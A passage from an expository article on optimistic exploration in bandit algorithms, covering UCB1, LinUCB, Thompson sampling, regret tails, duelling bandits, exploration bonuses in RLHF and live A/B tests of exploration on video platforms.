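| (0, 1) | 0.00 + 1.00 = 1.00 | 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.30 + 0.51 = 0.81 | 0.40 + 0.14 = 0.54 |

The learner shows science to all three readers. The technology reader gets it because similar readers liked it, and the politics reader gets it because the learner has no evidence about such readers. The estimate for the reader with mixed interests draws on what technology readers did, but a greedy learner would have shown that reader local news. If the first two politics readers ignore science, its index for the next one falls to 0.58 and the learner shows local news instead. Technology readers continue to see science.

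Li and colleagues give the formula α = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2), where δ is the probability of failure. At 95 per cent confidence, α is 2.36, and the learner would show science to seven politics readers in a row before giving up. They note that this value may be larger than necessary, and that tuning α can bring in more clicks. They tested LinUCB on more than 33 million recorded events from the front page of Yahoo, and it earned 12.5 per cent more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored readers' features. The advantage was larger when data were scarce.

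The guarantee for LinUCB is weaker than the one for UCB1. With K fixed options and d features, Li and colleagues give a regret bound of order √(KdT), up to logarithmic factors, so each additional feature makes learning slower. UCB1's logarithmic bound does not carry over directly, because the gap between two kinds of article changes from reader to reader. Krishnamurthy excludes such problems from his general proof for this reason, although he sketches how similar reasoning works if the readers are varied enough.

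### Sampling a model, or exploring at random

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, uses the same evidence but adds randomness. The learner begins with a prior, a probability distribution over models, and updates it with each result. In each round it draws one model from the updated distribution and acts as if that model were true. An option the learner knows little about sometimes has a high value in the drawn model, so the learner tries it, but less often as evidence against it builds up.

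In the example at round 100, a Thompson sampler that began by treating all success rates as equally likely would choose B with a probability of about one in nine. UCB1 is certain to choose B, and would keep choosing it for the next 25 rounds if B's average did not change. The sampler therefore gives up less immediate reward. It also attains Lai and Robbins's limit for several standard families of rewards, while UCB1 does not.

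Thompson sampling also works with LinUCB's model. Li and colleagues point out that θ̂ and A⁻¹ are the mean and covariance of a normal distribution over the weights, so the bonus is α standard deviations of the predicted response. A Thompson sampler would draw the weights from that distribution instead of choosing the weights in the ellipsoid that give the highest predicted response.

Thompson sampling requires a reasonable prior and a way to draw from the updated distribution. Li and colleagues criticized Bayesian methods in 2010 for requiring extensive work in advance to obtain good priors. UCB1 requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Its choices also depend only on the record, apart from ties, so an auditor can reproduce them. Thompson sampling is more convenient for a service that updates its estimates only once an hour, say, because it would divide readers among several kinds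 of article between updates, while UCB1 would show every reader the same kind.

The simplest alternative is to choose a random option with a small probability ε and the option with the best average otherwise. If ε stays constant, so does the loss per round. With ε = 0.1 and true success rates of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B, half of the random choices fall on B, so the learner loses an average of 0.01 successes per round. It therefore loses 100 successes over 10,000 rounds and 1,000 over 100,000. Under the idealized averages used earlier, UCB1 loses about 60 over 10,000 rounds and 100 over 100,000.

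Reducing ε in proportion to 1/t makes the regret logarithmic, but the proof by Auer and colleagues requires the designer to know a lower bound on the gap between the best option and the next. They also tested several algorithms for 100,000 rounds on seven problems with two or ten options. Random exploration nearly always did best when it used the best setting for each problem, but its performance got worse quickly when the setting was wrong. It also did worse when there were many inferior options of differing quality, because it tries bad options as often as nearly good ones. A version of UCB1 that shrinks the bonus when an option's rewards vary little did about as well without such careful tuning, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

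Random exploration is still attractive when the model is too complicated to compute a plausible set or a posterior distribution, since it only needs estimates. Its logs can also be used to test other algorithms. Li and colleagues could test LinUCB without showing anything to new readers because the choices in their recorded traffic were random. A log of UCB1's choices would not include how the same readers would have responded to the options it didn't choose.

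### The average hides a bad tail

All these bounds concern expected regret, the average over many runs of the same learner on the same problem, but a service usually gets only one run. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (Fan and Glynn, 2021) studies how bad a single run can be for algorithms that exactly attain Lai and Robbins's limit, such as KL-UCB and Thompson sampling. For many continuous rewards, including normally distributed ones, the probability that regret exceeds x is roughly 1/x, for x up to a constant fraction of T. Regret ten times as large is then only about ten times less likely. The expected regret still grows logarithmically, but the average of the squared regret grows almost as fast as T, or faster.

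Large losses usually start with bad luck on the best option, A. If A does badly in its first few tries, the learner takes it for an inferior option and tries it only about ln T times, so a run of that many unlucky results is enough to sustain the mistake. The probability of such a run falls only as a power of T, though it is still much smaller than a greedy learner's chance of getting stuck in the same way. A learner that overrates B keeps trying it, so the mistake lasts only if B is lucky a number of times proportional to T, and the probability of that falls exponentially with T.

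For rewards of 0 or 1, such as clicks, the tail is lighter. Fan and Glynn show that under KL-UCB the probability of regret above x falls roughly as x^(−κ), where

κ = ln(1 − μ₁) / ln(1 − μ₂),

and μ₁ and μ₂ are the two highest success rates. For rates of 0.60 and 0.40, κ is 1.79, so a loss ten times as large is about 60 times less likely. For 0.60 and 0.55, κ is only 1.15 and the factor is about 14.

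A larger bonus adds exploration that raises expected regret but makes very large regret less likely. If the designer multiplies the squared bonus by 1 + b, then for normal rewards the expected regret rises by a factor of 1 + b, and the probability that regret exceeds x falls roughly as 1/x¹⁺ᵇ instead of 1/x. UCB1's squared bonus is four times the one that KL-UCB would use for normal rewards with variance ¼, the largest variance possible for rewards between 0 and 1. By Fan and Glynn's result, the probability that UCB1's regret exceeds x should therefore fall at least about as fast as 1/x⁴.

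Algorithms tuned to the limit have no margin for error in their model. If rewards are normal and the best option's variance is twice what the designer assumed, expected regret grows almost as fast as √T, or faster. Streaks of good and bad results have a similar effect. In one of Fan and Glynn's examples, the best option succeeds 80 per cent of the time and the next best 70 per cent. If results are independent, κ is 1.34. If the best option instead succeeds 87.5 per cent of the time after a success and 50 per cent after a failure, κ falls to 0.58 and expected regret grows roughly as T^0.42 or faster. A larger bonus protects against moderate errors of both kinds.

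*Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (Panda and Agrawal, 2026) extends the analysis to much wider classes of rewards, including all bounded rewards and some that occasionally take extreme values. Panda and Agrawal give clinical trials as a reason to care about the tail, since large regret can mean that many patients received the inferior treatment. They prove that, for a generalized KL-UCB, the probability of regret above x falls at least about as fast as 1/x. The exact rate is known when rewards can take only a fixed list of values, but not for bounded rewards in general. They leave a closer study of Thompson sampling's tail to future work.

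### What the proof takes for granted

The regret bounds rest on four assumptions.

The learner's class of models must include the true one. Step 2 of the proof requires the true value of the best option to lie inside its interval. For UCB1 this requires little more than rewards between 0 and 1, but for LinUCB the response has to be a weighted sum of the features. Krishnamurthy notes that standard linear algorithms can have regret proportional to T when the response is not such a sum. Recent work he cites shows that regret can still be logarithmic if the model's error for each option is less than half of that option's gap, so the model has to be most accurate for the options nearly as good as the best.

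The expected reward from an option must always be the same, whatever its earlier results were. Auer and colleagues point out that successive results need not be independent as long as this holds. This condition rules out articles whose appeal fades and readers whose tastes change because of what the service has shown them.

The learner must be able to repeat its trials. The bound allows on the order of ln T / Δ² tries of each inferior option, and it assumes that each try loses at most 1 and has no effect on later rounds. This logarithmic loss is worth accepting only if there are many rounds in which to use what the learner has found out. The assumptions fail if an action does permanent damage or a reader leaves after one bad article.

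Finally, the reward must be the right goal. If the reward is a click, the theorem guarantees that the service will lose few clicks compared with always showing the most clicked kind of article. It doesn't guarantee that readers will be glad they read what they opened.

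## How does optimism work when people compare options?

A service that wants to know whether readers were glad they read an article can ask them to compare it with another instead of rating it. Most people find it easier to say which of two things they prefer, and one reader's 7 out of 10 may be another's 9. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) point out that asking people for numbers can be arbitrary or inefficient. A system can also infer comparisons from behaviour. For example, a search engine can merge the results of two ranking methods into one list and count each click as a vote for the method that supplied that result. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) designed a learning method for search engines that needs only such comparisons.

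The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects comparisons to rewards. It gives each option a reward r and sets the chance that a person picks A over B at

P(A over B) = e^(r(A)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two options have equal rewards, the chance that the person chooses A is 50 per cent. A gap of 1 in A's favour raises it to 73 per cent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 per cent. The learner never observes the rewards. The chance depends only on the gap between them, so rewards of 0 and 1 give the same chances as rewards of 5 and 6.

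### Duelling bandits

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues study a learner that picks two options in each round and sees only which one wins. Zoghi and colleagues assume that one option beats each of the others more than half the time, and they measure the regret from a duel as that option's average advantage over the two options in it. Suppose the best option, A, beats B 70 per cent of the time and C 60 per cent, which are advantages of 0.20 and 0.10 over an even chance. A duel between B and C then adds (0.20 + 0.10)/2 = 0.15 to the regret, and a duel between A and C adds 0.05. The only duel that adds no regret is A against itself, which in practice means showing people A alone, and it provides no information.

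Their algorithm, relative UCB, calculates an optimistic estimate of the chance that option i beats option j:

u(i, j) = (wins of i over j) / n + √(α ln t / n).

Here n is the number of duels between i and j, t is the round, and α is a constant above ½. An option's estimate against itself is always ½. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner keeps every option whose optimistic estimate is at least ½ against all the others, and picks one of these at random as the champion.
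2. It picks as challenger the option with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion.
3. It runs the duel and records the winner.

The table shows an invented record after 100 rounds, with α = 0.51, the value that Zoghi and colleagues used in their experiments.

| Pair | Duels | Result | Optimistic estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60 | A won 44 | A 0.93, B 0.46 |
| A and C | 30 | A won 18 | A 0.88, C 0.68 |
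| B and C | 10 | C won 7 | B 0.78, C 1.18 |

B cannot be champion because its estimate against A is below ½. If the learner picks A as champion, the challenger is C, whose estimate against A is 0.68. If it picks C, the challenger is A, whose estimate against C is 0.88. Either way, A and C meet in the next duel. The learner will pair A with itself only when C's estimate against A has also fallen below ½, which takes about 300 duels between A and C if A keeps winning 60 per cent of them.

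Zoghi and colleagues prove that the regret grows only logarithmically, and the version they published in 2014 sharpens the bound to order K log t for K options. Komiyama, Honda and colleagues later derived a tight lower bound for comparisons, similar to Lai and Robbins's for ordinary bandits, and gave the first algorithm to match it (*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem*, 2015).

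Relative UCB does not need the Bradley–Terry model, which rules out preferences that run in a circle, where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Zoghi and colleagues found such circles among 64 methods of ranking search results. Even so, more than 97 per cent of the subsets of these methods, at any given size, had one method that beat all the others.

### Training a language model on comparisons

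Developers also use comparisons to train language models, which produce a written response to a prompt. A language model's policy π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, describe its online form, training repeats three steps:

1. Fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores each response, so that the recorded comparisons are as likely as possible under the Bradley–Terry model.
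2. Update the policy to earn high scores while keeping it near a reference model, usually the language model as it was before this stage of training.
3. Sample pairs of responses from the updated policy, ask people which they prefer, and add the answers to the record.

The second step maximizes

J(π, r) = average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model's policy. The KL term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, and here it measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The constant β sets the strength of the pull towards the reference. The best policy has an exact formula:

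π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the reference model gives the better one only 1 per cent of the time. If its reward is higher by 1, the best policy gives it 2.7 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 99.6 per cent of the time when β is 0.1. A small β therefore lets training move a long way from the reference model.

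Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, rearranges this formula to express the reward in terms of the policy. It then fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

### Waiting for a good response to turn up

In the basic loop, exploration comes only from the randomness of the policy's own responses. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, call this passive exploration and show how slow it can be. They consider problems with only two possible responses and any β below about 0.087. For some reference models, DPO with fresh comparisons in every round has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best achievable value of J for

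½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds.

At β = 0.01 this is about 134,000 rounds, and at β = 0.005 it is about 36 billion.

The reference model may almost never produce the better response. Suppose it does so once in 268,000 tries. With two samples per round, the learner needs 134,000 rounds on average to see the response once, and until then it can't learn the response's value from comparisons. Yet if the response is better by 1 and β is 0.01, the best policy would give it almost every time, because the factor e^(1/β) is e¹⁰⁰. Unlike the greedy learner that abandons option A for good, this learner would eventually find the better response, but possibly far too late to be useful.

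This result describes the worst case over reference models. If the reference model already produces good responses fairly often, sampling from it soon finds them. The result matters most when developers want a model to do something it still rarely does, such as produce a new and correct proof, the example Xie and colleagues use.

### A bonus that changes nothing

An exploratory bonus is meant to make the learner seek out such responses. A common form changes the first step of the loop, so that the developer chooses the reward model that minimizes

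L(r) − κ · max_π J(π, r).

L(r) measures how badly the reward model r fits the comparisons, and κ > 0 is the weight on the bonus. The bonus favours reward models under which the best policy would earn a high reward. It has the same form as Kumar and Becker's reward bonus.

In October 2025 Li and colleagues proved that, with the KL penalty, training with this bonus yields exactly the same set of policies as training without it.

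The reason is that comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. Take a prompt with two responses that the reference model gives equally often, and set β = 0.5:

| Rewards | Chance that a person picks the second | Best policy's share for the second | Best achievable J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 73% | 88% | 0.72 |
| 5 and 6 | 73% | 88% | 5.72 |

Both rows fit any set of comparisons equally well and lead to the same policy, but the bonus is larger by 5 in the second. The learner can therefore increase the bonus by raising every score for the prompt by the same amount, without becoming more optimistic about one response than another.

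Li and colleagues prove this by computing the maximum J, which for each prompt is β log Z(x), where Z(x) is the average of e^(r(x, y)/β) over the reference model's responses. They then write the reward in terms of the policy, as DPO does, which fixes the constant. The bonus becomes β times the logarithm of the sum of the policy's probabilities. That sum is always 1, so the bonus is always 0.

Kumar and Becker's bonus works because their learner observes actual rewards. In the example with options A and B, both candidate models had to predict that B succeeds half the time, so a model could predict a higher best reward only by predicting a higher reward for A. But comparisons don't reveal the overall level of the rewards, so a learner that sees only comparisons can raise its estimate of that level without fitting the data any worse.

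The proof applies to the bonus in this general form. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods based on this bonus still worked in practice, because their designers had altered it. XPO, a method by Xie and colleagues, penalizes the policy for giving high probability to responses sampled from the reference model. This penalty does vary from policy to policy, and Xie and colleagues prove that XPO needs far fewer comparisons than passive exploration can require. Another method subtracts the reference model's average score from the reward, which removes the constant so that it can't affect the bonus.

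When the developer replaces KL with another measure of distance from the reference model, the common bonus can discourage the responses it was supposed to encourage. Li and colleagues show that for a broad family of such measures, the bonus is largest when the policy equals the reference model.

### A repair, and how much it helps

Li and colleagues call their repair the General Exploratory Bonus. To offset the pull towards the reference model, they replace the reward inside the bonus with one that also depends on that model's probabilities. In one version for KL, the bonus reduces to the average of −π(y|x) over responses y from the reference model. Maximizing it lowers the probability of each response in proportion to how often the reference model gives it, which leaves more probability for responses the reference model rarely gives. In practice, they apply the bonus only to responses that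 lost a comparison, so that training does not make the winners less likely.

They tested three versions on two language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, over three rounds of the loop. One measure was how often the trained model's response beat the original model's. With the KL penalty, the results were:

| Training method | Win rate, Mistral | Win rate, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
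| Common bonus, unaltered | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| Three earlier bonus methods | 77.6% to 79.7% | 71.6% to 74.2% |
| General Exploratory Bonus | 79.7% to 81.0% | 74.3% to 75.0% |

The first two rows are identical, as the proof implies. With two other distance measures, the unaltered bonus did worse than no bonus in three of four comparisons. The repaired bonus improved results in ordinary training by only one to three percentage points.

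The gains were larger on problems where good responses were rare, which is where passive exploration should struggle, according to Xie and colleagues' theorem. Li and colleagues collected about 12,000 mathematics problems that a language model had failed to solve in two attempts, and trained the model on them with and without the bonus. They then measured the share of test problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the share was 23 per cent without the bonus and between 28 and 29 per cent with it. On a set of olympiad problems, it rose from 58 per cent to between 65 and 66 per cent.

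The repair uses rarity as a substitute for uncertainty. Li and colleagues call a bonus optimistic if it favours a response more strongly the less often the learner has sampled it. They cannot calculate that frequency over all of training, so they use the reference model's probability instead. But a response can be rare because it is nonsense, or rare under the reference model even though later rounds have already tested many similar responses.

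### Bonuses that depend on the comparisons so far

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate uncertainty from the record of comparisons. They describe each response by a list of 512 numbers taken from the internal activity of the reference model. For a pair of responses, ψ is the difference between their two lists. The bonus is

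b = (width) · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), with V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ,

where the sum runs over past comparisons and λ is a small constant. This is LinUCB's bonus, applied to the difference between two responses. It is large when past comparisons have said little about that kind of difference.

Zhang and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. The bound is tighter when the comparisons cover the features well. In the version they run, the bonus sits inside an S-shaped function, so it strengthens the push only towards responses that training has already made much less likely than they were under the reference model. This suits their goal of keeping a policy from dropping a promising kind of response after a few unfavourable comparisons.

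After three rounds of training, the model's win rate on prompts like those in training was 74.1 per cent, compared with 72.5 for DPO, 72.9 for XPO and 73.2 for another bonus method. The 0.9-point lead over the closest rival is less than twice the reported margins of error of about half a point, so it is weak evidence on its own. In a programming test, the model solved 18.8 per cent of medium problems, compared with 15.2 for the best rival. Its lead on hard problems was only 0.3 points.

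*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that optimism can work with many distance measures other than KL. Its bonus depends on how much the plausible reward models disagree about the gap between two responses' scores. A learner can satisfy the common bonus by adding a constant to every score for a prompt, which defeats the bonus's purpose. It cannot satisfy this bonus that way, because the constant leaves all the gaps unchanged. The same is true of Zhang and colleagues' bonus.

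Wu and colleagues prove that the regret of their optimistic algorithm, measured against the best achievable J, grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. With a KL penalty, the bound is proportional to 1/β, whereas passive exploration may need a number of rounds exponential in 1/β. Regret grows this slowly because the penalty makes the best policy change smoothly with the rewards, so a small error in the estimated rewards causes a loss proportional to the square of that error, much as in linear-quadratic control. The theorem assumes that the true reward model is on a finite list of candidates and that the reference model gives every response some probability.

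Calculating this kind of uncertainty can take a lot of computation, so Wu and colleagues also propose a method without an explicit bonus. It more often samples the responses whose probability would change most if the estimated reward were slightly wrong. In small simulations with ten possible responses, this method did better than the optimistic one.

Greedy sampling, which uses the estimated rewards without a bonus, was also competitive in these simulations. Wu and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the policy random, so even a greedy learner explores a little. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' result, because the randomness helps only if the policy gives good responses a reasonable chance. That is easy to arrange with ten possible responses, but a language model can produce an enormous number and may almost never give some of the best ones.

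### Uncertainty about the options and about the person

All these methods for training language models assume one reward function for everyone, but a learner that serves individuals may be uncertain about both the options and the person. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) considers a service that recommends hotels. Each hotel has an average score for each of several qualities, such as price and cleanliness, and each user has a weight for each quality. A hotel's value to a user is the sum of its average scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that quality. The learner knows neither the scores nor the weights at the start.

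Users in this model state their priorities in their requests, for example by asking for a "cheap and clean hotel". Cao and colleagues treat each request as a ranking of qualities and use an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the weights. These rankings, too, leave a constant undetermined, but here the constant can change which option is best:

| Weights for price and cleanliness | Hotel X (scores 0.2 and 0.9) | Hotel Y (scores 0.9 and 0.6) |
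|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

Both sets of weights predict the same rankings of the two qualities, but hotel X has the higher value under the first set and hotel Y under the second. Raising both weights by 1 adds a hotel's total score to its value, and Y has the higher total. In RLHF, by contrast, the constant adds the same amount to every response to a prompt and leaves the best policy unchanged. Cao and colleagues prove that a learner that estimates weights from rankings alone can have regret proportional to the number of rounds.

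Their algorithm therefore also learns from the overall value that users report after each choice. It picks the hotel with the highest sum of estimated value and two bonuses. One bonus covers uncertainty about the hotel's scores and shrinks as more users try that hotel. The other covers uncertainty about the user's weights and shrinks as that user tries hotels with different combinations of qualities. A well-known hotel can still be worth recommending to a new user, because the user's response helps the algorithm estimate their weights. For each user, regret grows at most in proportion to √(T log T), compared with √T log T for an earlier method that did not use the rankings.

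*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system that helps users choose a language model. The system, CUPID, assumes that a user has hidden priorities, such as accuracy, speed and low cost. In each round, it shows responses from the two models with the highest upper confidence bounds and asks which the user prefers. It then uses the answer to update its estimates of the models and of the user's priorities. Because CUPID assumes that similar models will suit the user about equally well, each comparison also provides information about models that weren't shown.

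In tests with 25 language models and 20 simulated users, CUPID found a suitable model every time. Relative UCB succeeded in only a third of runs for three of the four types of user, and in none for the fourth. It learns about a pair of models only from duels between those two, and 25 models form 300 pairs, so it is poorly suited to a user who will answer only a few questions.

### Which methods have people tested?

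Most of these experiments used simulated judges. Zoghi and colleagues simulated clicks from people's earlier judgements of which documents were relevant. Xie and colleagues used a preference model to choose between responses. Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues used reward models, but in some experiments they instead checked mathematical answers automatically or ran program tests. Wu and colleagues ran only numerical simulations. Cao and colleagues used numerical simulations, existing hotel and beer reviews, and users simulated by language models.

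Simulated judges let researchers compare methods over many thousands of duels, but they leave out much of what makes people difficult to learn from. In Li and colleagues' main experiments, the response with the higher score always wins, so the judgments never conflict. A person may tire, change their mind or find two odd responses equally unhelpful. An exploratory bonus could make these problems worse, since it deliberately produces unusual responses. The measured gains therefore show that the bonuses find responses that a fixed judge scores highly, but not how many comparisons a developer would save with human judges.

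Nguyen and colleagues tested CUPID with 51 participants, who entered prompts and picked the response they preferred without knowing which language models or selection method they were using. CUPID and a rival method that did not account for cost then each selected a model, and participants rated both models. CUPID's choices were cheaper and received similar or better quality ratings. Its advantage was larger when participants followed their own unstated priorities than when the researchers gave them explicit ones.

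The study supports CUPID as a whole but does not isolate the effect of optimism, because CUPID also accounts for cost and accepts written hints about what the user wants, and the rival method did neither. A direct test would have people use CUPID with and without the exploration bonus.

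## Does exploration help the people on a real platform?

Live tests on large video platforms suggest that exploration helps new videos find an audience. Some evidence suggests that viewers benefit too, but it is less direct. Companies ran nearly all of these tests on their own systems and mostly inferred viewers' satisfaction from their behaviour.

Exploration could lead viewers to new interests, improve the catalogue by finding an audience for good videos that few people had seen, or benefit the platform by making people visit more often or stay longer. The platform can benefit even if viewers don't, for example if people stay up late watching and regret it the next day.

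### Why ordinary tests miss the benefit

Companies usually evaluate a change with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the new system or the current one and compares the two groups. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these tests often show exploration having a neutral or negative effect on engagement. Users who see unproven videos are worse off immediately, while the benefit takes longer to appear and also reaches users on the current system.

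Suppose that without exploration, viewers respond to 40 of every 100 videos. In a test, exploration lowers this number by 1 for the viewers who receive it, but it also finds videos that later raise the number by 2 for everyone, including the comparison group. The exploring group ends up at 41 and the comparison group at 42, so the test shows a loss of 1, even though launching exploration for everyone would have raised the number from 40 to 41.

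The benefit of exploration spreads between the groups. Both choose from the same catalogue, so a video that becomes popular in one also reaches the other, and the platform trains both groups' models on the same records. In a small test, the benefit may not show up in either group. Su and colleagues note that exploration typically covers only 1 to 5 per cent of traffic, which is often too little to change those records much.

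*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the error from shared training data "symbiosis bias". Brennan and colleagues found signs of it in a live test that promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. Among the countries without the promotion, engagement with recent content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in the countries that had it. This is a correlation, and they do not present it as rigorous proof.

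### Splitting both the users and the videos

Su and colleagues at Google studied a short-video platform with billions of users. To prevent exploration in one group from affecting the others through a shared catalogue, they split the videos as well as the users, for example by giving each group 5 per cent of both. Users in each group could see only that group's videos. The shares of users and videos had to match because 5 per cent of users exploring the whole catalogue would hardly change it.

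Users in the comparison group got the existing system, which had no explicit exploration. Users in the exploration group got the same system for most of their feed, but it reserved some slots for videos that were new or had received few positive interactions. It picked candidates for these slots by their similarity to what the user had watched. The system explored on a fixed schedule, without the confidence bounds that an optimistic learner uses.

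The reserved slots would raise a video's numbers even if nobody particularly liked it. Su and colleagues therefore stopped promoting a video once it had passed a set number of positive interactions, and counted only the interactions that came afterwards. The exploring group had more successful videos at every level:

| Positive interactions after promotion ended | Period | Increase in number of videos |
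|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | 119% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | 59% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | 48% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | 51% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | 54% |

The increase of roughly 50 per cent over three months held even for the most popular videos, so exploration led to major successes as well as minor ones. The difference in the seven-day counts also widened as the test went on. Su and colleagues found that creators in the exploring group were making more videos that later found an audience.

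This is strong evidence that exploration benefits the catalogue and creators, but weaker evidence that it benefits viewers, who would otherwise have watched something else.

### From a larger catalogue to satisfied viewers

Su and colleagues ran a separate four-week test of how shrinking the catalogue affects viewers. One group, with 5 per cent of traffic, kept the full catalogue, and a second group of the same size lost a random share of it. Each user in the second group lost the same videos throughout, but different users lost different ones, so no video disappeared from the platform. The system nominated extra candidates so that the ranking model had as many videos to choose from as before.

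The outcome was the number of "satisfied daily active users", meaning people who used the platform that day and had satisfactory interactions. A model predicted which interactions were satisfactory by extending some people's answers on satisfaction surveys to everyone else, so the measure's accuracy depends on those predictions. The measure also combines satisfaction with attendance, so it falls if people enjoy the platform less or if fewer of them come.

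The number of satisfied daily users fell at every size of removal tested, and the loss grew over the four weeks. The loss was roughly proportional to the drop in the number of videos that found an audience. Su and colleagues conclude that exploration improves long-term satisfaction by helping more videos find an audience.

That conclusion doesn't follow directly, because removing videos at random is not the reverse of adding new ones. A viewer may miss an established favourite more than they would value another new video. Su and colleagues warn that the relationship may hold only within a certain range and that the benefit of a larger catalogue may level off. The argument also leaves out any loss of satisfaction among viewers who saw the reserved slots, since the study gives no satisfaction figures for that experiment.

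Su and colleagues also measured the value of what the system learns. The system explored for one group of users and not for another, each with 5 per cent of traffic. The researchers trained a separate model on each group's data, then used both to serve recommendations without exploration. The model trained on exploratory data produced higher user satisfaction, and its lead kept growing over three months. Since neither model was exploring, the difference came from better data. This is the study's most direct evidence that exploration helps viewers later, though it does not account for what the first group gave up during exploration.

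### A live test of the neural linear bandit

Su and colleagues also tested the neural linear bandit, a form of Thompson sampling that explores where the model is uncertain. The platform's neural network already predicted whether a user would watch most of a video, and its last layer described each user-video pair with 128 numbers. The existing system ranked videos by the predicted score. The neural linear bandit instead draws a score at random from a normal distribution centred on the prediction. The standard deviation has the same form as LinUCB's bonus, with the 128 numbers in place of the reader's features.

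For six weeks, 0.3 per cent of traffic used the neural linear bandit and another 0.3 per cent used the existing system. The bandit had more satisfied daily users. Its users had positive interactions with 1.25 per cent more topics, and positive interactions with new videos rose by between 1.2 and 2.6 per cent, depending on the videos' age. In a separate test that split both users and videos, 5.3 per cent more videos passed 100 positive interactions within a week and 5.7 per cent more passed 1,000. These gains are much smaller than those from the reserved slots.

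The gain in satisfied users more likely came from the videos the exploring group saw than from what the system learned, because both groups shared a catalogue and the test was tiny. Su and colleagues suggest both that these viewers discovered new interests and that people who watch short videos prefer new ones. If the second explanation accounts for most of the gain, a rule that favoured new videos might have done as well without estimating uncertainty.

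The study measured the benefit to the catalogue more directly than the benefits to viewers or the platform. Its main evidence that viewers discovered interests is the rise in topics. The count of satisfied daily users combines the platform's gain with the viewers', so the study did not separate the two. The method also explored videos much more than people. Its uncertainty estimates were higher for new and unpopular videos, but hardly differed between active and inactive users.

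### When the worse algorithm wins the test

Besides hiding part of the benefit, shared data can make the worse of two algorithms look like the better one, as Li, Wang and Wang (2025) show in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*. In their model, two users arrive in each round, each algorithm serves one of them, and both algorithms learn from the data from both users.

Suppose a greedy learner competes with a UCB learner in the earlier example, where option A is better than option B. On its own, the greedy learner may stop choosing A permanently. In the test, the UCB learner keeps trying A and adds the results to the shared record. A's average recovers, and the greedy learner returns to A without having given up any reward to explore.

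When the greedy learner runs alone, its expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds T. Li and colleagues prove that this regret stays below a constant when the greedy learner shares data with UCB. The UCB learner's regret still grows at least as fast as ln T, so the greedy learner does better in the test on average. But if the company then launched it for everyone, no learner would be exploring, and the greedy learner's regret would again grow in proportion to T.

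The error depends on why the worse algorithm is worse. If it explores too little, it can benefit from the other algorithm's exploration and come out ahead in the test. Exploring too much hurts its performance whether or not it shares data, so the test still identifies the better algorithm. Li and colleagues prove this second result for UCB and random exploration with different amounts of exploration.

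They also propose a warning sign for gradual rollouts, which companies often use for new algorithms. If the average result across all users falls as the apparent winner's share of users grows, the winner may have been relying on the other algorithm. The proofs cover simple bandit problems with fixed success rates. On a real platform, the average could also fall for unrelated reasons, such as the season.

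In simulations by Brennan and colleagues, giving each algorithm its own training data reduced the bias, as did splitting both users and content. But each algorithm then had less data to learn from, which can hurt one more than the other.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Isolation*, measured how much viewing time fell when users and content were split into experimental groups at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Every group used the same recommendation system, so any difference came from the design of the experiment. With 10 per cent of viewers in each group, cutting the share of creators they could see from 70 to 10 per cent reduced viewing time on exploratory content by 12.3 per cent. The effect on the whole feed was about a tenth as large.

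A larger platform may not solve this. In Shen and colleagues' model, a viewer watches the best match available. If outstanding matches are rare but valuable enough, keeping a share p of a large catalogue reduces the expected quality of the best match by a fraction

1 − p^(1/α),

where a smaller α means that outstanding matches account for more of the value. With α = 10, for instance, keeping a tenth of the catalogue loses 21 per cent, whether the full catalogue holds a million videos or a billion.

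This affects how to interpret the 50 per cent rise that Su and colleagues found. Both of their groups had a reduced catalogue, so the comparison was fair. But new videos faced less competition there than they would in the full catalogue, and the rise might be different if the whole platform explored. Shen and colleagues found that viewers at another company engage less when they have fewer videos to choose from, which also supports the removal test.

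### Exploration guided by language models

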